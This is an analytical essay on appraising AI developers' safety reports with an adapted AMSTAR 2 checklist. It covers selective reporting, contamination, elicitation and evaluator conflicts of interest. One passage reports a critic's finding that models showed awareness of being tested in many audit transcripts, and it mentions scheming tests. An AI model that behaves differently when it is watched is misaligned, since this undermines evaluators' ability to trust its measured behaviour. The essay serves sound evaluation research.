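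Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. There is a good argument for this, since a single score on a narrow test is weak evidence of whether a real attack would succeed. But an overall judgement also gives a developer more room to reach the conclusion it wants. The developer could keep this flexibility and still write down in advance which combinations of results would change its decision.

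Developers can also change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, near the front, updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. AMSTAR 2 allows reviewers to depart from their protocol if they justify it, and developers should be allowed to change thresholds on the same condition. An appraiser would still want to know whether Anthropic had already seen affected results before it changed the thresholds.

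### Tests, variants and runs left out

Item 7 requires reviewers to list the studies they rejected. Developers have more ways than reviewers to leave out results, because they can also choose which versions of a model and which repeated runs of a test to report. The best-documented case of this selective reporting involves a leaderboard rather than a safety report.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image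 leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Picking the best result inflates a score even when all the variants are equally good. If luck follows the usual bell curve, the highest of several runs will on average be:

highest score ≈ true score + c × standard deviation

Here c grows with the number of runs, from 0.56 for two runs to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The lowest score is below the true score by the same amount.

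If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question on a 100-question test correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 questions.

| Number of runs | Average highest score | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 63 | 57 |
| 5 | 66 | 54 |
| 10 | 68 | 52 |
| 20 | 69 | 51 |

The model is the same in every row. On a real test the spread is usually smaller, because a model gets some questions right every time. A developer would like to report the highest score on a test of useful abilities and the lowest on a danger test. If it treats 55 as the threshold for concern, this model will usually pass on the lowest of five runs. A developer that reports the highest of several runs on a danger test is being cautious, since attackers can also try again.

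Singh and colleagues tested how much chance affects scores by submitting two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

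How much a company gains from testing many variants is less clear. The paper gives two figures for its simulation, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. They can't both be right, because testing more variants should give a larger gain. By the formula above, the first figure implies an average gap of about 73 points between any two variants, and the second a gap of about 30. The observed gap of 38 is closer to the second, but one pair is weak evidence.

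Developers often, and reasonably, try several variants and release the best one. The published score misleads when readers take it for a single measurement, or when the version on the leaderboard differs from the one customers get. Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the two versions matched. Retesting the chosen variant on fresh data would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which the site would permanently publish every submitted score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Their interest is a reason to check the analysis, but the test with identical copies is easy to interpret regardless of who ran it.

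These findings cover the leaderboard up to April 2025, and its rules may have changed since. Developers now sometimes publish more than one configuration themselves, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but readers still can't tell from a table of two configurations how many variants or runs the company tried first.

Developers also mention tests without giving the results. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.5*, his commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, that Google had done this often in its brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic had done it several times in about 150 pages. A developer can have a good reason to withhold a result, for instance if it would point attackers to a gap in DNA screening. Under item 7, it could name the test and give that reason. Readers are worse off when a developer never mentions a test, because they don't know to ask about it.

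### Coverage in place of a literature search

A developer mostly creates its own evidence, so an appraiser should check whether its tests cover the dangers experts already know about. A developer that tests a model's knowledge of viruses but not of toxins has left a gap, however good its virology tests are. Other developers' cards are a convenient place to look for such gaps, since one company may test for a danger another has overlooked.

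The developer should also include what outsiders have found, especially when it is unfavourable. If independent researchers have published a way around the previous model's safeguards, the new report should state whether it still works on the new model. Judging whether a report covers the relevant findings takes knowledge of the field. In medicine, Shea and colleagues similarly recommend that an appraisal team agree on the relevant questions and likely biases before it starts, and get expert help where needed.

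### How a model test can be biased

The usual risk-of-bias questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, rarely apply to a test of a model. The problems to look for instead are weak elicitation, test questions the model saw in training, faulty graders and missing human baselines. How the first three can favour the developer depends on what the test measures.

| Fault | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of refusals or good behaviour |
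|---|---|---|
| Weak effort by the tester | The score is too low, which favours the developer | Weak attacks fail, which favours the developer |
| Questions seen in training | The score is usually too high, which counts against the developer | The model may behave well only in familiar cases, which favours the developer |
| Faulty grader | Rejecting correct answers favours the developer | Missing harmful answers favours the developer |

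To judge elicitation, an appraiser can check whether the tester used a version of the model trained to refuse, what tools the model had, and whether more time or more attempts raised the score. If the score was still rising when the tester stopped, the model's full ability is probably higher. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on large computing budgets or on settings that the public can't use. That is a drawback for customers who want to know what they will get, but a large budget is a good sign in a test for dangerous abilities.

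Training data sometimes includes test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5 to state that the training data had included the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on those questions with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. In the cards it compared, Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did.

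A tester can avoid the problem by using unpublished material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for the test from seven academics. The model can't have read the answers in a journal, but 21 results are too few for a precise score.

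Graders, who may be people or other AI models, make errors too. A second grader can check a sample of the answers, as AMSTAR 2 recommends for choosing studies and extracting data. But AMSTAR 2's minimum of 80% agreement is too lenient when harmful answers are rare. Suppose two graders each flag five harmful answers out of 100, and never the same ones. They would pass with 90% agreement, despite disagreeing about every answer that either one flagged.

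A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, such as the experts' average on the September card's virology questions with images. The appraiser should check who the humans were, how long they had and whether they had a reason to try hard. A careless group makes the model look more dangerous, while a group of world-class specialists may make it look harmless even if it outperforms the people it would actually help.

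Under the rewritten item 12, a developer that has found a weakness should estimate how much it matters. For example, models may act differently if they realise they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this awareness affecting the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for version 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

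### Why pooling mostly falls away

A virology quiz and a planning exercise with five teams measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. An average could also hide the most important result, because an attacker needs only one dangerous ability. Item 11 still applies when a developer averages repeated runs of one test or combines several tests into an index. A developer rarely has enough tests of the same effect for the funnel plot in item 15.

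Without pooled numbers, the developer has to describe the evidence in words. Shea and colleagues warn that medical reviewers who do no meta-analysis may highlight individual studies without allowing for their risk of bias. For most system cards, appraisers therefore have to rely on items 13 and 14 in place of the statistical items.

### Proposed critical domains

Appraisers may adapt AMSTAR 2's list of critical domains, and six would be reasonable for a safety report.

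| Proposed critical domain | AMSTAR 2 item | Why a failure undermines the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | 1 | Readers can't tell which model the scores describe or how much depends on its protections |
| Thresholds set before testing | 2 | The developer can decide afterwards that any score is acceptable |
| Coverage of threats and outsiders' findings | 4 | The model may be dangerous in a way that nobody tested |
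| List of omitted tests, variants and runs | 7 and 15 | Favourable results may be a selection from a mixed set |
| Bias in the tests, above all weak elicitation | 9 | A low score may reflect the tester's effort and not the model's ability |
| Conclusions that reflect the tests' weaknesses | 13 | Readers may come away more confident than the evidence allows |

Shea and colleagues did not make item 1 critical, presumably because readers can still tell which treatments a review covers even if its question is vague. Item 1 belongs on this list because two configurations of one model can pose very different risks. This list omits the item on meta-analysis because developers rarely do one.

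The conflict-of-interest item is harder to carry over. Every developer has an interest in releasing its own model, so declaring it tells readers nothing new, and counting it as a flaw would fail every in-house report. Reports do differ in how the company manages the conflict. People who tried out AMSTAR 2 noticed that medical reviewers often disclosed their interests but didn't explain how they had managed them. Appraisers who think outside review is essential could reasonably make conflict management a seventh critical domain.

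How much each domain matters also depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, elicitation in the ability tests matters most. If it instead assumes that the model has the ability and relies on safeguards, weak elicitation matters less and weak attacks on the safeguards matter more.

Shea and colleagues chose the AMSTAR 2 items with an expert group that ranked proposals privately, but no such group has reviewed this list. Nobody has tested whether reports that fail these six domains have wrong conclusions more often. Turning the answers into an overall rating too soon would also be a mistake, since most reports might end up in the lowest category, as the heart-failure reviews did.

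### A scored example

The following scores are illustrative. One appraiser applied seven adapted items to the biology chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A proper appraisal would need two people working separately through the full card and the August risk report. Asterisks mark proposed critical domains, and "open" means the listed evidence doesn't justify an answer.

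| Adapted item | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards* | Anthropic describes one model with two levels of protection. Some ability scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version | Partial yes |
| Thresholds set before testing* | Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable on two virology tasks. About the next card, Mowshowitz complained that outsiders couldn't tell what higher score would have changed the decision | Partial yes at best |
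| Coverage of threats and outsiders' findings* | The tests include virology, DNA screening, chemistry and a fictional crop disease, the last with an outside partner | Partial yes |
| List of omitted tests, variants and runs* | Anthropic reports the result of a DNA test that it distrusts and plans to retire, but this doesn't establish that it reports every test | Open |
| Elicitation* | Anthropic used the helpful-only version, which still refused or underperformed at times, and believes this made no significant difference | Partial yes |
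| Human baseline | Experts averaged 0.221 on the virology questions with images | Yes, for that test |
| Conclusions that reflect weaknesses* | Despite mixed results, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons | Yes, for known weapons |

The chapter supports two claims that deserve different levels of trust. Anthropic assumes that the model can give significant help with known weapons. Poor ability tests can't make that assumption too favourable, so a reader should concentrate on the evidence about safeguards.

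For new weapons, Anthropic concludes that the model can't yet replace rare experts. This conclusion favours the company and depends partly on what the model failed to do, so weak elicitation or a missing test could make it wrong. Anthropic itself distrusts the DNA test, so the model's poor result on it offers little reassurance. Using an earlier version also matters more here, because the released model may be more capable.

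An overall rating would be premature while one critical item is open. The score for thresholds also depends on the appraiser. Someone who accepts a numerical mark on two tasks would give a "partial yes", while someone who requires a rule linking the scores to the release decision could give a "no". Under AMSTAR 2's usual rule, that "no" would limit the overall rating to "low".

### The objection that a system card is not a review

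A developer could object that a system card describes a product and shouldn't be marked down for failing to be a systematic review, which it never claimed to be. The objection is right about the official rating. An AMSTAR 2 rating of a system card would be meaningless, because Shea and colleagues wrote the tool for reviews of healthcare treatments and excluded even some kinds of medical review. Some of its standards would also be unrealistic on a release schedule. SecureBio, for example, had 18 days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

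The items that carry over apply to a system card because the developer draws a conclusion from its test results. When a developer concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, readers have good reason to ask how it chose the tests, what it left out and what result would have changed its mind. Many of these questions would not arise if it published the results without a conclusion.

A system card may be closer to the file that a drug company submits to a regulator than to a systematic review. But a drug regulator can demand the underlying data and refuse approval. Most readers of a system card can do neither, so they depend more on what the developer reports. Several of the adapted items would take the developer little work, because its staff already know which version they tested and which results they left out.

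## What existing appraisals of developers' reports have found

Several research groups have graded what AI developers publish about their models. Each group built its own instrument, and none of the appraisals described here used AMSTAR 2. Most scored how much developers disclose, and only a few tried to judge whether the tests were good enough to support the developer's conclusion.

### How much developers disclose about each test

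STREAM is the instrument most like a medical reporting checklist. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, where a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What a report should state |
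|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat behind the test, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the scoring rules, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers drew out the model's ability |
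| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply to human graders and three to automatic ones. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline therefore has 23 applicable criteria.

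Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report partly met a criterion if it contained every element on a minimum list, and fully met it if it also contained all or most of a longer list. A developer that withheld a detail for security reasons could still get credit if a third party had vouched for that detail.

| Report | Test | Criteria partly or fully met |
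|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and on knowledge related to weapons | 5 of 19 |

The companies left out different things. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google reported confidence intervals and no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including eight in full.

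No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have overturned its conclusion. Developers may worry that an example question would help attackers or leak into training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, which would largely avoid both risks.

These results need some allowance for timing, because all three reports came out before STREAM and the companies could not have been trying to meet it. Many of the heart-failure reviewers had likewise started work before AMSTAR 2 existed. But Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports would probably have done worse.

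None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers tests that a developer ran but left out of its report, and this gap matters more than any of these scores. A company could omit its most alarming test and describe the others fully without lowering its score. McCaslin and colleagues justify their standard partly by the history of other industries. They say Merck, for example, deliberately obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, which a checklist that starts from the published results would not have caught.

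### What a database of 100,000 results can show

Reed and colleagues read three reports closely. By contrast, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to check a database of results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843, and the body gives 101,955. The software checks whether someone could rerun a test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether different sources agree.

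A record needs only a few settings to pass the first check. The basic ones are the maximum length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. Records for tests of AI agents need more details. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

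These figures partly reflect how the database was compiled. Its records come from conversion software, copied leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that a developer reported in a system card counts as missing if nobody transferred it. Ghosh and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That may be true, but someone reading the original system card could find settings that the database lists as missing.

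The documentation figure has a similar weakness. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, or three of 28 fields. Many of those fields come from separate documentation cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark probably had no card, which would explain most of its low score even if its creators had documented it well elsewhere.

Two smaller studies avoid this problem by starting from the developers' own documents. *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and examined whether a reader could confirm each one using only the information released with it. By its six-part rubric, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the test conditions. A claim that fails this check may still be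 true, but the reader has to trust the developer.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to fill in a short standard summary for three models. (*EvalCards* and *Evaluation Cards* are separate projects.) They gave no scores, but their notes show what a missing detail looks like in practice:

- For OLMo 2, an open model, the developer reported safety as one average across six datasets. A reader couldn't tell whether the model did badly on, for example, toxic language.
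- For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no specific safety tests in the documents they examined.
- For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google's blog post mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave none of its findings.

The OLMo and Qwen models are small, so these gaps matter less than they would for a leading model. The single safety average still illustrates why the adapted AMSTAR 2 items mostly leave out pooling.

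### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

Audit Cards, the scheme from Staufer and colleagues, covers the circumstances of a test more than its technical details. They scored each report on nine features, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The figures here come from the first version of the paper, which covers 20 reports, and the sample size differs between versions.

| Feature | What a report should explain | Average score |
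|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What the evidence can't establish | 1.30 |
| What | The system tested and the purpose of the test | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | The reasons for choices of method | 1.10 |
| Review | Independent checks, corrections and contact details | 1.10 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | The premises that link the test to the real world | 0.56 |
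| Access | The evaluators' time, computing power and access to the model | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. (For assumptions, the individual scores in the paper average 0.60, not 0.56, but the overall figure is right.)

Three of the 20 reports earned one point each for integrity, and the other 17 earned none. Even this low score overstates how well the reports did, because those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human baselines rather than with the evaluators.

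Outside evaluators did no better on integrity. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government AI safety institutes, and all seven scored zero on this feature. Only Google and Cohere scored any points on it. Across all features, the seven reports averaged 0.97 by the individual scores, compared with 0.80 for the 13 developers' reports. A reader who turned to an outside evaluator because the developer has a conflict of interest would not have learned from these reports who had paid the evaluator.

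There may be innocent reasons for this. One person who writes such reports told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. Also, only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the same study require or recommend disclosure on integrity.

The averages are less useful than the scores for single features because a high average can hide a serious weakness. Shea and colleagues advise against adding up AMSTAR 2 answers for the same reason. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, 1.44, but Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on this model covered only the version with its safeguards on.

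*Evaluation Cards* adds some evidence on how often anyone checks a developer's results. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. That party was often an outsider, especially for safety. Only the developer had reported results for 15.1% of the pairs in the category for AI agents and 0.8% in the safety category. However, the safety benchmarks are probably public question sets that anyone can run, not the tests of weapons-related abilities for which a developer switches the safeguards off.

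Where several parties reported a score, their disagreements are hard to interpret. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, and in 51.9% of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation. Ghosh and colleagues emphasise the second figure more, but it covers very few results, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance.

If two testers each ran the 100-question test from the previous section once, on a model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time by chance. A gap of this size doesn't mean either tester made a mistake.

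### When a missing detail changes the conclusion

The conclusion of an incomplete report may still be right, but Reed and colleagues give two examples where the missing information would probably have changed a reader's mind.

In its report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of SecureBio's virology test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Each question had one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggested that the new model was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models.

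OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not at fault for concealment. However, it did not warn readers that the easier format might hide an improvement. It had given a clear explanation of this kind for the test on laboratory protocols, which it had made harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

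The second example is Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

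Their comparison is also flawed because, as they acknowledge in a caption, the experts took the harder version of the virology test while the model took the easier one. This mismatch, which was also a problem in the o3 example, makes the model look better against the experts than it should. The other five comparisons don't depend on it.

In both examples, the missing information made the model look less capable than it probably was. Two cases chosen as illustrations can't establish a pattern, but a developer would have the least reason to notice errors in this direction.

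Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in 2025 that developers' test results mostly do not support their safety claims. He was criticizing developers' reasoning, so they can't answer him just by disclosing more. The Gemini example shows how he could be right. If a model matches experts on a test, its score is poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, unless the developer explains why the test is too easy or too unlike a real attack.

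The criticism is weaker where the developer relies on safeguards rather than low scores. Anthropic does this for known weapons but not for new ones.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to grade quality as well as openness. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, and seven experts graded them from A to F in six areas. The risk assessment area covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people, outside testing, independent review, and rewards for reporting weaknesses.

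| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

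The overall grade covers more than a company's safety reports. Its 37 indicators include whistleblowing policies, military work, user privacy and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The risk assessment grade is the one to compare with an AMSTAR 2 rating, and the three leading companies have the same grade on it.

Small differences in the overall grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 at which a C+ starts on the usual American scale. If one of seven equally weighted experts had marked it a third of a grade higher, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The same change would have lifted Anthropic to a B-. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far too large for such a change to matter.

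The index's written comments, which judge whether the testing is adequate, are more informative than its letter grades. The index credits Anthropic with solid tests of scheming and automated AI research, with strong elicitation, and OpenAI with a broad range of tests. It faults xAI for having no data on automated AI research and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

The experts' evidence still depends heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarised developers' tests with notes such as "High level of detail" and "Quantitative results with expert baselines". A company that tests well but publishes little would look bad in such a summary, unless it gave more detail in the survey.

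Critics of developers' reports also disagree about what good practice is. The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones linked to risk. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement, and would be satisfied if the developer published, in advance, examples of results that would raise its estimate of the risk.

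### How far to trust the graders

AMSTAR 2 came with a test of whether different appraisers give the same answers. The appraisals of AI developers offer much less evidence on whether appraisers agree.

| Appraisal | What it mainly measures | Who scores | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, using STREAM | Disclosure about each test | Two analysts for most tests, then a discussion among three | No figure |
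| Staufer and colleagues | Disclosure about the circumstances | The researchers, by hand | No figure in their description of the scoring |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Disclosure, source and consistency | Software | High agreement, but on a different task |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices | Seven experts | Individual grades are confidential |

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, two reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers into categories and agreed closely, with kappa values between 0.865 and 0.895. That agreement supports the study's choice of what to look for, but not the accuracy of the software that reads developers' records.

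For most tests, two of Reed and colleagues' analysts worked separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then settled the differences by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. For the Gemini report, only one analyst made the first assessment. The final scores don't show how often the analysts had disagreed, and the researchers say that reasonable people could reach different answers with the same rubric. Agreement is probably high on whether a report gives the number of questions and lower on whether it describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". When Perry and colleagues tested AMSTAR 2, raters agreed far more on factual items than on matters of judgement.

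The people who grade developers' reports can have conflicts of interest too. The team behind STREAM includes staff of METR and SecureBio, which test models for developers. SecureBio's virology test appears in all three reports that Reed and colleagues graded, and one of their examples favours the version that SecureBio recommends. Reports also earn credit under STREAM when an independent third party vouches for details that the developer withholds, and organisations like these could do that work. These interests don't make the criteria wrong, and people who run such tests know best which details matter, but they are a reason to check whether the criteria would look sensible to someone who doesn't sell or build evaluations.

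Intellectual commitments are more common than financial ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write the checklist they then applied. Anka Reuel worked on both Audit Cards and *Evaluation Cards*. Sneha Revanur, one of the experts for the AI Safety Index, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. People who believe that developers disclose too little are the most likely to build a tool for measuring disclosure, and they may choose criteria that developers fail. Money from developers could instead make appraisers more lenient. Sanmi Koyejo, a senior author on *Evaluation Cards*, receives research support from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others, which the paper discloses.

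Letting developers respond is one safeguard. Reed and colleagues sent their draft assessments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing them. AMSTAR 2 allows similar corrections. The AI Safety Index relies on a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that refuses loses credit directly and also gives the experts less information. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect a refusal to cooperate as well as poor safety work.

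The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), publishes developers' answers alongside its scores, as in the *Google Transparency Report* from the December 2025 edition. Asked how it acquires training data, Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" and described the data in general terms, such as web documents, code, images and audio. This answer scored 0 because Google had not stated which methods it uses. The point was only for disclosure, so the score doesn't imply that Google's methods are bad. Readers can compare the answer with the reason for the score and decide whether it was too harsh.

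## What developers and their outside evaluators should disclose

Every developer has an obvious interest in releasing its own model, so merely declaring that interest tells readers nothing new. A useful disclosure has to cover something that varies between reports. Developers can differ in who chose the tests, who could delay the release, whether the testers' pay or shares depended on it, who edited the text, and what they removed. The argument for publishing these facts runs as follows:

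1. Readers already know that the developer has an interest in release.
2. How far this interest can distort a report depends on how the developer organised the work.
3. Readers can't work out those arrangements from the test results.
4. Readers who knew the arrangements could judge the report better.
5. Publishing the arrangements would cost less than it is worth.

### Objections to the argument

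Readers can guess that a company wants to sell its model, but they need an ordinary statement of interests to learn that the head of testing has a bonus tied to the launch date. Such a statement can also reveal an interest they didn't suspect, for example when a developer has quietly paid for a benchmark that looks independent. The first premise therefore holds only for the fact that the developer wrote the report.

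Suppose two companies publish the same low scores. In one, the product team picks the tests after seeing early results, and the head of sales approves the report. In the other, a safety team sets the tests in advance, and a committee whose members own no shares can delay the release. The second company's scores deserve more trust. Share ownership matters because honest advice can lower the value of the adviser's own shares. If a safety lead holds $2 million of company shares and expects a delay to lower the price by 5%, recommending the delay would cost that person $100,000 on paper.

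A company could satisfy such a disclosure rule by setting up a committee that never delays anything. The best protection against this is to ask what the committee has done as well as how it is set up. A reader learns more from "the committee has considered nine releases and delayed two" than from a description of its powers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a precedent. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst an attacker could do with them. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

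As with medical trials, readers can't rely on judging the tests alone. They can't tell from the results which tests were never run, or from the text which sentences the legal department softened.

The fourth premise is the least certain, since medical peer reviewers' ratings hardly changed when they saw authors' disclosures. However, those disclosures covered only who had an interest. If a company also discloses how it handled the conflict, readers can use that to decide what to check. For instance, if the product team chose the tests, a reader should look for dangers that the tests miss. An experiment is needed to show whether readers would do this.

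Disclosure mainly threatens staff privacy, trade secrets and security. Privacy is the easiest of these to protect. A developer can say that every member of its release committee owns shares without revealing how many each person has. In a team of two, even that would disclose something about each person, but people who help decide whether to release a dangerous product can reasonably accept this, since company directors disclose far more.

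Trade secrets are a better objection to publishing what the developer removed, because a full description of a deleted passage would reveal the secret. A developer can instead give the number of removals and the reason for each, and have an outsider read the passages. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with an outsider's statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. An outsider has to make this statement because a company could label an embarrassing passage a trade secret.

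These objections don't defeat the argument, but they do mean that a developer can withhold names, individual finances and the details of attacks. It must still disclose who chose the tests and who could have stopped the release.

### How outside evaluators are paid

An outside evaluator usually has less to gain from a release than the developer does, but readers know less about the evaluator's interests. It may receive money, free use of the model, or access it can't get elsewhere.

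Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation.

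METR, by contrast, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on a particular result, the evaluator may still need the client's goodwill to be hired again. If a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 for each of five releases a year, no single contract rewards a favourable finding, but losing the client would cost the evaluator $1 million a year. The case for fees is that they let more organisations do this work. According to its list of updates, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and few other evaluators could raise as much. Donors also have opinions about AI, so an evaluator without clients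 isn't free of outside interests.

METR still depends on developers despite its policy. It uses free tokens from them, and it describes this use as significant. At the list price, 10 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $400,000, so free use can be worth as much as a fee. Access to unreleased models is a bigger problem, because METR could pay for tokens out of its donations but can't buy access to a model that isn't for sale. An evaluator that offends a developer may lose the chance to test the developer's next model early, whether or not money is involved.

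Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, says it has to compete with the leading developers for the staff it needs. She previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as did Geoffrey Irving before he joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Former employees know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would run worse tests. But they may still own shares in the developer, and an evaluator's current staff may hope to work there. Medical journals already ask authors to disclose interests from the previous 36 months, and evaluators could use the same period for staff who worked on an evaluation.

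### Who may publish the findings

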